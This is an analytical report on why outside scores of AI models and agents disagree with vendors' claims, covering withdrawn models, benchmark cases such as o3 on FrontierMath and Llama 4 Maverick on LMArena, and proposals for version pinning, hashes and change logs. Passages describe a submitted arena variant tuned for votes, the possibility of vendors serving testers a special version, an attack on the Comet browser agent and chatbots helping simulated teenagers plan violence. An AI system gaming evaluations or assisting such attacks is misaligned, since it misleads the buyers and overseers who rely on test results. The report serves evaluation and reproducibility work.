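Abraham and Bucknall describe four kinds of difference between hosts, two of which concern when a model is withdrawn. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired `command-r-03-2024` on 15 September 2025, 338 days before Bedrock's end date of 19 August 2026, and neither company published a notice explaining the gap.

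If a host retires a model later than its developer does, a tester may still be able to re-run the model there. But it is risky to treat the host's copy as equivalent to the developer's. Azure applies content filters to GPT-5 models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have the same filters. Hosts may also store the weights at different precisions.

Readers can learn little about these problems from the hosts' overall scores. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four on the hosting questions, but only Together AI discloses the precision of the models it serves.

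### Terms that may forbid benchmarking

If vendors don't link their evaluations to the models they serve, outsiders can run their own tests, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that may restrict this. Cohere explicitly bans using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", even though it was among the best at disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which a company could try to apply to benchmarking. Together AI, a model host, also bans benchmarking.

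In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a competing-products clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, and Abraham and Bucknall give no example of a company using such a clause against an academic or a prospective buyer. They count six companies whose terms could plausibly cover benchmarking, and only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The clauses may still deter testers, especially those who depend on the same account for other work.

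### Few evaluations of whole agents

Published evaluations mostly cover models rather than the agent products built on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and business platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, using public sources and corrections from developers, but did not test the agents.

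They found evidence of outside safety testing for only three of the 30 products (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and no information about it for 23. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25. Only four products had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine products had reported results on capability benchmarks.

The index's researchers recorded each agent's latest update only to the nearest month and noted the exact model checkpoint "if available". They did not record whether vendors kept change logs, so the index cannot be used to count the vendors that do.

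Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight of the index's safety topics, but its entries for the risks evaluated, the internal results and the outside testing all refer to the system card for a model, Opus 4.5. The entries do not include the version of the Claude Code app Anthropic used, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. Even a complete record linking the tested model to the one being served would not have covered the three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code outside the model in spring 2026.

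Most agents from smaller companies run on another company's model, so connecting an old test with the current product requires disclosures from both companies. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. A tester would need HubSpot to disclose its own changes and the model it selected, and OpenAI to disclose any changes to that model. HubSpot reports that an outside firm simulated attacks on Breeze, but does not give the methods or results.

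Vendors' own benchmark scores can be just as hard to trace. DeepSeek published results for V4-Flash on public coding-agent benchmarks and gave the effort level and sampling settings. But it ran the tests in its own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, which it had not yet released, so outsiders could not repeat them even with the same model and settings.

### What a search of public documents can miss

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives some idea of how reliable these searches are. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The scorecard had only one rater, so it has no comparable measure of agreement.

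The researchers then sent each company its provisional scores. The companies replied with corrections, clarifications and new disclosures, and the average score rose by about ten points, with AI21's rising by 19. Some of these points came from information the companies had not previously published, so the increase does not only reflect what the scorers had missed.

In a second, more direct check, people and an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources for information about six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and people found information that the agent had missed on eight. Careful readers therefore miss much of what companies publish. Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples, which makes their scores of zero more reliable than an ordinary failure to find information,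 but they do not report asking the companies to check the scores.

The two studies broadly agree on versioning. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring models: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Four of the eight companies in both studies disclosed such a protocol, which is similar to the scorecard's finding that five of nine document a snapshot that customers can pin.

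All 13 companies had a change log, but the logs were not necessarily complete. OpenAI's log, for example, had no entry in January 2026 for the cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time.

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for risk evaluations. Five companies (AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. These findings mostly concern models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and some companies may have changed their practices since.

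A document may be missing because the vendor changed the product without announcing it, changed nothing, or keeps detailed internal records that it does not publish. Staufer and colleagues allow for this by writing "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist.

Comparing disclosure with measured changes would be more informative, but there is little evidence. Fireworks AI had the lowest score of the seven hosts and the most changes per endpoint-year in the hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues, though the two studies have few other companies in common.

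### Re-running published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published research that used commercial models. Of 85 papers with language-model experiments from two 2024 software-engineering conferences, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those 69 seemed to provide everything needed to repeat the work, but the experiments ran for only five of them.

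The researchers repeated each of these five studies up to 30 times, within a budget of about $500 per study, and checked whether the original results fell inside the range that covered 95% of their own. They partly reproduced two of the studies and could not reproduce the other three. The table gives examples from three of the studies.

| Task | Original result | 95% range in repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
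| Translating Python code | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Translating Go code | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Summarising Java code (score) | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 |
| Summarising PHP code (score) | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 |
| Finding security flaws (precision) | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |

Random variation between runs cannot explain the drop in the translation results, but a silent update is only one possible cause. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a snapshot, and they used `gpt-4-0613`. They also had to build their own software environment for running the translated programs. The original team may have used a different snapshot, or the new environment may have rejected programs that the old one accepted.

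In the newer runs, the Java result improved and the PHP result got worse. The result for finding security flaws counts as reproduced, but the range is so wide that an original figure of 55% or 80% would have counted too.

Most of the papers failed for ordinary reasons. Of the 85, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided material too incomplete to use. Eight did not name the model. Among the 18 that looked promising, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of software libraries. Withdrawn models affected five of the 18, and Angermeir and colleagues identify this as the only obstacle specific to commercial models. The conference's publisher had given some papers a badge certifying that their materials were reusable, but half of those papers did not meet the badge's requirements a year later.

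The audit covers studies from two conferences that used one vendor's models, mostly on simpler tasks than agents now perform. The researchers did not ask the original authors for help, which might have made it possible to reproduce more of the results. Agent studies would probably be harder to repeat because they have more parts that can go missing, including the scaffold, the tools and the state of any websites used.

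OpenAI promises not to change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that promise, but too few of the papers had pinned a version.

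## When an outside score and a vendor's claim disagree

A vendor reports that its agent solves 60% of a benchmark, and an outside tester gets 55%. The lower score counts against the vendor's claim only if the two tests meet four conditions.

An outside score and a vendor's claim are comparable only if both tests ran on the same served system, including the scaffold and filters. A shared model name does not guarantee this. In an audit of four chatbots, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) treated the consumer app and the API for the same model as separate systems.

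The tests must also cover the same period, unless the vendor's claim is about a fixed version that testers can still reach.

An outside score and a vendor's score can be compared only if the tests used comparable settings and tasks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

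An outside score contradicts a vendor's claim only if the gap between them is larger than chance variation would explain. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and it could not distinguish the differences from chance. A tester who gets 75% on that benchmark has therefore not contradicted a vendor who reports 79%.

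### A five-point gap on identical tasks

Suppose the vendor and the tester each ran the same 500 tasks once, and the standard deviation between identical runs is 1.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. The five-point gap is 2.4 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. The choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, since both sides used the same ones.

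That calculation assumes the vendor published a typical run. If it ran the benchmark ten times and published the best result, its figure would beat the tester's by five points or more about 6% of the time, even if both had tested exactly the same agent. With one run each, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

Even if chance is unlikely to explain the gap, the vendor may have done nothing wrong. It may have tested one snapshot in May and moved its customers to another in June, in which case both scores are correct. It may have allowed more time per task. But it is also possible that the 60% was never true of anything customers could use. A reader can't tell from the two scores alone which of these happened.

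To find out why the scores differ, the tester needs a record of the model snapshot, scaffold version and settings the vendor used, and the dates of its runs. If the vendor's version is still available, the tester can run it in their own setup. Two or three runs should be enough when the gap between the scores is large.

| Vendor's version in the tester's setup | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
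| Scores about 60% | The vendor changed the agent between the tests |
| Scores about 55% | The two setups differ, or the vendor's figure was too high |
| No longer available | Nobody outside the company can tell |

If the score stays at 55%, results for individual tasks can narrow down the cause further. A five-point difference is 25 tasks out of 500. If the tester's agent ran out of time on most of the tasks that only the vendor's agent solved, the time limit is probably responsible.

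A tester who also gets 60% has to meet the same conditions before confirming the vendor's claim. The vendor might have switched to a weaker model while the tester allowed more time, so that the two differences cancelled out. The tester's score might also be too imprecise to confirm much. With 50 tasks, a score of 60% is compatible with a true success rate from about 46% to 74%. People tend to investigate only when scores disagree, so these errors are less likely to be noticed.

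### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, then its strongest reasoning model, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published a score of about 10% for the o3 that OpenAI had just released. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points out that both the model and the benchmark may have changed between the two scores.

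OpenAI had given some warning. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in December that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did far more computation on each problem than usual. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%, according to Dataconomy, but the higher number became the headline.

GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's three possible explanations for the disagreement. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more computation, or a different set of problems. Its figure may have come from the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, whereas Epoch AI used 290 problems from February 2025.

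The difference in problem sets probably cannot explain the gap by itself. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed every one of the 110 additions, it would still have scored 15.5%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four standard errors.

The evidence for a change of version is better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public model was "a different model tuned for chat/product use". It added that every computing tier OpenAI had released was smaller than the version the foundation had tested.

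Epoch AI's score shows that customers should not have expected 25% from the released model under Epoch AI's settings, but it does not show that OpenAI's score was false. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the extra computation. Finding out would require running the pre-release version at ordinary settings, which only OpenAI could do.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath questions and has the statements and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access makes an independent test more valuable, though it is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

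Retesting o3 on the current version of the benchmark would not resolve the dispute, because the new score would not be comparable with either of the first two. Epoch AI released this second version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine each model's rating. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison reproduces, cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version".

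The Maverick version on LMArena was not the one Meta released. Meta's documentation described the variant as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the variant tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The released version placed 32nd after LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

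Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But nothing in the entry indicated that the result did not apply to the freely available model. A Meta spokesperson called the variant "a chat optimized version we experimented with", according to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. In a statement quoted in Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and said it had changed its own policies.

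The rating of 1417 was probably a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental variant, but readers took it as a rating of the released model. The dispute therefore concerns only the first condition. It was also much easier to settle than the dispute over o3, because Meta had published the weights of the standard Maverick and LMArena could add that model to the same ranking for people to vote on.

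### Brave's security tests of Comet

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, with an AI agent that can act on the user's behalf. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own agent, found a security flaw in it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, give these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity |
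| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and releases a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave retests and finds that the flaw "appears to be patched" |
| 20 August | Brave publishes its findings |
| After publication | Brave finds that the protection is still incomplete and reports the problem again |

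An outsider who tested Comet on 26 July, 28 July and 13 August could have got three different results, all correct. Because Brave gave dates, readers can match each result to a stage of the repair. A report that dated the vulnerability only to "summer 2025" would have been much less useful to Perplexity or to anyone repeating the test.

According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications later said, "This vulnerability is fixed", and added that the company had worked with Brave to repair it. This seems to contradict Brave's last update, in which Brave wrote that Perplexity had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack" it had described. The two statements may not conflict, because a kind of attack is broader than one vulnerability. Perplexity could have blocked the original demonstration while leaving variations of it possible.

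The later failure also has more than one possible explanation. Brave's test on 13 August may have been too narrow, or Perplexity may have changed something afterwards. Brave's account supports the first explanation, but readers cannot rule out the second because the timeline gives dates without Comet's version numbers.

Chance matters in security retests too, because an agent may resist an attack on one attempt and fall for it on the next. If an attack works 20% of the time, a series of five attempts will fail completely about a third of the time, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the vendor has fixed the flaw. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 consecutive failures. This result applies only to the exact attack tested, and a real attacker would try others.

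### GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tests coding models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. To compare them on equal terms, it runs every model in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that gives the model only a command line. To check its setup, it also ran three OpenAI models in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The table gives the scores from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

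| Model | Vendor's figure | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

OpenAI reported 57.7%, which is 7.2 points above the 50.5% from Terminus-2. The Codex run shows that the scaffold could account for 4.2 of those points. Without that run, a reader might suspect that OpenAI had exaggerated. For the two smaller models, the scaffold accounts for most of a much larger gap.

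The remaining three-point difference for GPT-5.4 could be chance. If the noise is similar to that in the SWE-bench Verified experiments, two single runs have to differ by more than about 4.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. All three Codex runs came out below OpenAI's figures, so there may be a small systematic difference, but three models are too few to be sure.

CAIS hid each project's history and blocked GitHub, where an agent could find the published fixes. If OpenAI's runs left either one open, its scores could be slightly higher for that reason. The computers or time limits may also have differed. CAIS gave each task eight processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes.

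The near-perfect match for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that the choice of scaffold made no difference. CAIS used its standard scaffold, Terminus-2, rather than one chosen by Anthropic, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points above Anthropic's own figure. Terminus-2 may have helped both models, with some other difference cancelling the benefit for Opus 4.5. Both the match and the gap could equally be noise.

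Mixing standardised and vendor-run scores can also distort a benchmark's history. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a top score of 23.3%, by GPT-5 in a scaffold called SWE-Agent. OpenAI later wrote that frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But CAIS found a gap of about 25 points between GPT-5's scores in Codex and Terminus-2. If the 80.3% came from a vendor's own scaffold, part of the rise may come from scaffolds that are better, or better suited to the model.

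An outside tester and a vendor can also agree on a score but misinterpret it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include some broken tasks, perhaps because their tests accept incomplete solutions. An outside tester could reproduce that score exactly without showing that the model had solved 80% of the problems.

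### When the company says it has changed the product since

The most common recent disputes of this kind concern chatbots. In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios in which a simulated teenager asked for help with violence. Eight of the ten usually gave some help. Hart reports in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* that when the results came out in 2026, Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Meta said it had made an unspecified "fix".

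Google and OpenAI were probably right that their models had changed, because vendors often release new ones in the months between a test and its publication. The change matters to a parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot today, but it does not make the original result wrong for people who used the products in November. It also does not show that the new models do better on these scenarios, since they might do worse.

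Outsiders would find it hard to check a vendor's claim that its product has improved since a test. No company in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard disclosed which snapshot its chatbot used, so a tester could not run the November version alongside the new one. The companies could have run both versions privately and published the results. A reply with the names of the old and new versions, the date of the switch and the new score is much more useful than a statement that the product has improved.

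The same doubt applies to good results. Claude was the only chatbot that reliably discouraged the simulated attackers, and the researchers asked whether it still would. Anthropic had recently rolled back a safety pledge, although this alone is not evidence that Claude's behaviour had changed.

A dispute over ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 concerned a period of only hours. OpenAI launched this set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute confirmed after the launch that its accounts had the new mode and repeated the same prompts. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in all.

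One of the protections is meant to alert a linked parent when a teenager may be in danger. The testers received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after conversations of up to an hour. OpenAI replied that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The company told Fried that linking two accounts can take several hours (*Not safe for kids*, 2026).

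If OpenAI is right about the delay, the testers measured accounts on which the alerts had not yet started to work. Fowler (2026), replying for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests and that the testers also saw failures long after the delay had passed. A parent who linked an account at the time of the tests would not have known about the delay either.

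The testers did receive four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute took this as a sign that alerts depend on an account's history. But those accounts also had weeks to finish linking, so the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation too. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, leaving it unused for several days and then starting the conversation. OpenAI could also compare its record of when each account finished linking with the times of the testers' messages.

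CCDH retested the alerts on one linked teenage account in each of four countries. The Irish parent received two notifications, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). The alerts worked at least sometimes, but with only one account per country, the differences could reflect region, chance or the state of each account. The retest resolves OpenAI's objection only if the accounts had finished linking before the tests began.

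The two sides also disagreed about crisis referrals. Fowler reports that, on prompts where clinicians thought a referral was needed, the share of answers mentioning a hotline fell from 33% before the new mode to 23% after it. OpenAI said that its larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18. Both could be true, because the total number of hotline messages can rise when more teenagers talk about a crisis, even if ChatGPT mentions a hotline in a smaller share of its answers to them.

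The ten-point drop could be luck if the clinicians had flagged only about 100 prompts, but probably not if they had flagged 300. Even if the drop is real, the new mode may not have caused it, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. Testing adult accounts with the same prompts on the same dates would help distinguish the effect of the new mode from that of a model change.

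Part of the dispute was about how long a delay parents should accept, which further tests can't decide. Testers posing as teenagers on adult accounts waited a week for ChatGPT to detect their age and switch them to the new mode, and it didn't. OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to show that the switch would never happen. Fowler objects that even seven days without the protections is too long.

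## What pinning, repeated trials, timestamps and change logs must provide

Many disputes over scores would be shorter if testers and vendors had recorded which version they tested and when. Their main tools for settling these disputes are pinning a version, repeating trials, dating each run and logging changes. Each addresses a different cause of conflicting scores, so a test that relies on only one can still mislead.

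### Pinning the whole agent

Pinning part of a product rules out changes to that part as the reason two tests gave different scores. A dated model snapshot fixes the weights, but an agent's score also depends on its scaffold, prompts, settings and routing, and each of these must be pinned separately.

A tester can pin much of a command-line agent without the vendor's help. They can install a numbered release, turn off automatic updates, save the instructions the app sends, and set the effort level instead of accepting the default. They can choose a regional endpoint and, where the product allows it, turn off fallback to other models. They can't pin anything on the vendor's servers, such as hidden system messages, classifiers, routing rules and numerical precision. To let testers pin those too, the vendor would have to offer one identifier for the whole served system, so that a request for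 version 12 always gets the same prompt and filters as well as the same weights.

Even a complete pin leaves chance, and it does not fix test conditions such as the time limit or the state of a website.

The need for prompt security fixes gives vendors a good reason not to freeze everything. After Brave reported the flaw in Comet, Perplexity released a first fix within two days, and its customers should not have had to wait for someone to finish a benchmark. But a vendor can patch its customers' version at once and keep the old one in a closed test environment, with no real accounts or private data for an attacker to steal. If the old version is too dangerous even for that, the vendor can withdraw it, give the patched version a new number and publish scores for both on the same tasks. Testers then cannot repeat the old test, but they know that a security fix is the reason.

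A pinned version also stops being what customers use. To address this, a tester can run it alongside the current product, set up with the updates and default settings a customer would get. If only the current product's score falls, an update is the likely cause. If both scores fall, the tester should look at something the two versions share, such as the vendor's servers or the tasks.

Old versions cost money to keep, because a large model occupies expensive chips even when few people use it. Replicate hosts models for other developers, and its *Official models* says that it keeps over 100 popular models loaded at all times. Users of its other models may have to wait for one to start, and mostly pay for the hardware time they use. A vendor could limit the cost of retired versions by loading them only on request and charging testers for it. Loading the largest models would be slow and fairly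 expensive, but testers could book a few days in advance. The vendor would need to keep each version only long enough for others to check its published scores.

### Content hashes and hardware attestation

Replicate also identifies each version by a content hash, a short string calculated from the files themselves. Changing a single byte gives a completely different string, so two packages with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, authors publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix a bug in its code or update a software library, so a version covers more than the weights. Abraham and Bucknall found that old versions remain available under their hashes and that no other company in their sample offers an equivalent.

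This method has gaps. Users call Replicate's official models without a version, and the company updates them, so an official model's name works like an alias. A hash also identifies what the customer requested but doesn't prove what ran. Abraham and Bucknall write that a tester who recorded the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical. But a tester who cannot download the files and calculate the hash still has to trust Replicate to run the right ones.

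Hardware attestation could replace part of that trust. Some manufacturers build a secret key into their processors. The chip hashes the software it loads. When a tester sends a random number, the chip signs a statement containing the hashes and that number, so the vendor cannot reuse an old statement. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate, then compares the hashes with those in the published evaluation. If the attested software also checks the model file's hash when loading it, a match is good evidence that the machine is running the evaluated model. The vendor only has to publish the hashes, not the weights.

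Attestation covers only what runs on the attested machine. A filter or router in front of it could still alter requests or send them elsewhere. One agent run can involve hundreds of requests to many machines, so each response would need a signature from a key that exists only inside an attested machine. The tester also has to trust the chipmaker, and hardware of this kind has had security flaws.

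A vendor could still serve testers a special version. Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars is a precedent, mentioned in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The simplest defence is to buy ordinary accounts that the vendor can't connect with the tester, and compare their results with those from an account the vendor knows is the tester's. Terms of service that restrict benchmarking make this riskier for the tester. Public hashes would also help, because customers could check that they get the same version as the testers.

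### Trials spread over days, accounts and regions

Repeating trials reduces random error, but it doesn't remove lasting differences between the original test and its reproduction. If the product has changed since the original test, running it nine times only gives a more precise measurement of the changed version.

The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference that matters, as in the sample-size formula. Guidance for testers tends to be less specific. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released AI 800-2, draft guidance on benchmark tests, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It calls for repetition to be a basic requirement, and comes from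 researchers who ran each task five times when they studied the reliability of 14 models. They are right that one run is not enough, but no single number suits every test. With a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5 points between runs, five runs of each version have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.7 points, which is precise enough for only some buyers.

When and where the tester makes the runs also matters. Suppose that runs made together have an SD of 1.5 points, and that the product's average also varies from day to day with an SD of one point, for instance because of server load. Ten runs then give these standard errors:

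| Schedule | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs on one day | √(1.5²/10 + 1²/1) | 1.11 points |
| Two runs a day for five days | √(1.5²/10 + 1²/5) | 0.65 points |
| One run a day for ten days | √(1.5²/10 + 1²/10) | 0.57 points |

Each schedule costs the same, but the first gives an error almost twice as large as the third. The ten runs from one day would also agree closely, so the tester would probably report too small an error. The same reasoning applies to accounts and regions. If a vendor has put an account in one group of an A/B test, a hundred runs from that account provide no information about the other group.

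A tester who records the day, account and region of each run can estimate how much each contributes to the variation in results, for example with a generalised linear mixed model. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applies this method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks and finds that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Repeating a test is expensive, but the cost depends on the question being asked. *Claude Code*, a page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard, lists results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Each result cost between $65.58 and $331.79, depending on the model. If scores on repeated runs had a standard deviation of five points, detecting a ten-point difference would take four runs of each version. The eight runs would cost about $700 at the price listed for Opus 4.5, or $2,650 at the price for Opus 4.1. A student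 might not be able to afford that, but a company about to buy the agent for hundreds of programmers easily could. The page gives the model behind each result but not the version of Claude Code, so even someone with the money could not be sure of repeating the same test.

Saved trials cut costs when the benchmark changes. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes a system that gives each task a version number. A "patch" does not meaningfully affect scores, so testers reuse the old trials. A "minor" change alters only the grading, so they regrade the saved output without running the agent again. A "major" change alters the agent's environment, so they have to rerun that task. If maintainers make minor changes to ten of 100 tasks and major changes to five, a tester has to rerun the agent on only five. Once a vendor withdraws an agent, nobody can rerun it, but anyone who saved its output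 can still correct a grading error.

### A time for every run

A report's date is usually its publication date, so testers also need to record when each run started and ended, because a fault may last only hours. During Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, the share of misrouted requests peaked in a single hour. A report dated "August 2025" cannot show whether a run fell in that hour. A 90-minute run could fall only partly inside it, so the log should also give the time of each request.

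Dates can be ambiguous too. A sample text in STREAM gives the final version of a model a timestamp of 15/12/2024, with the day first, and a public release date of 1/20/2025, with the month first. Readers therefore cannot be sure whether an earlier version's timestamp, 1/11/2024, means 1 November or 11 January. Writing dates in year-month-day order avoids this ambiguity, and giving times in UTC lets testers in different countries put their runs in order. The sample's timestamps also identify versions of the model, not runs of the test.

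Dating every run lets a tester match runs with a vendor's notice, even one that appears weeks later, as Anthropic's incident reports did. The timestamps do not by themselves remove any cause of disagreement, but they let the tester mark the affected runs. If only the report were dated, the tester would have to doubt every run. If the vendor never dates its change, timestamps can show roughly when scores moved but not why.

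### Change-log entries that testers can use

A useful change-log entry gives the dates a change began and finished reaching users. It names the models, app versions, plans and platforms affected, and describes how behaviour changed. For a Claude Code bug in spring 2026, an entry could read: "From 26 March to 10 April, Claude Code dropped earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug was fixed in version 2.1.101 and did not affect the API." Since vendors often discover such bugs late, they need to add backdated corrections to the log and mark each with the date they added it.

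Most logs fall short of this. Of the nine model companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored, two mark changes relevant to safety and two offer a machine-readable log. A machine-readable log would let a tester's script check for updates before every run. It would also let the vendor send testers every change and show customers a summary, which would address the objection that a complete log buries users in trivial detail.

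With a good change log, a tester can attribute a different score to a known change instead of guessing. The log can't rule out changes that the vendor missed or left out, and it doesn't show whether chance or different test conditions affected the score.

Benchmark operators also need to keep change logs. Android Bench, a benchmark on Google's site for Android developers, moved to a new test framework on 8 July 2026, the same day it added models such as Claude Fable 5. Because its change log records the move, readers comparing those models with earlier ones can see that the new framework may account for part of the difference.

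### A protocol for a coding agent

Suppose a vendor advertises that its coding agent solves 60% of a 500-task benchmark. A tester wants to know whether customers get that result and whether it holds for two weeks. A difference of three points or more would matter. With an SD of 1.5 points, the formula gives four runs of each version. The tester plans six to get a usable estimate of the SD and to have enough left if a change splits the series.

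The tester runs three agents. The first is the current product, installed as a customer would install it, with automatic updates on. The second is the pinned version that the vendor tested. The third is a control, a model with published weights in an open-source scaffold, which the tester runs on their own machine and never updates.

Before the first run, the tester writes down the claim, the number of runs and the rules for discarding results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the EU, calls this preregistration and describes it as best practice. It matters because a tester who has seen the scores can easily find a reason to discard those that don't support the claim.

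The tester then runs six sessions over 16 days, at different hours, each from a different account, with three accounts in each of two countries. In every session, all three agents attempt the same tasks at about the same time and in random order. If the tester instead ran the pinned version one week and the current product the next, a fault on the vendor's servers in either week would look like a difference between the versions. The six-session schedule averages over days and accounts but can't separate their effects, because each account is used on only one day.

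At the start and end of each session, the tester sends short probes to the vendor's API to check whether the model's output has changed. The probes don't detect changes to the scaffold, so the tester also saves the app's version number and the prompt the app sends. With two probe checks in each of six sessions and a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, there is an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. The tester therefore repeats any probe that signals a change before acting on it.

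The control reveals changes in the environment, such as a software library that has disappeared from the internet. It is even more important in tests of browser agents. If a shop adds a pop-up to its checkout page, the control will probably have trouble with it too. But a control that already fails most of the tasks has little room to get worse, so the tester should choose one that solves a fair share of them. A website may also block one agent and let the other in. Saved screenshots and copies of the pages help identify such cases.

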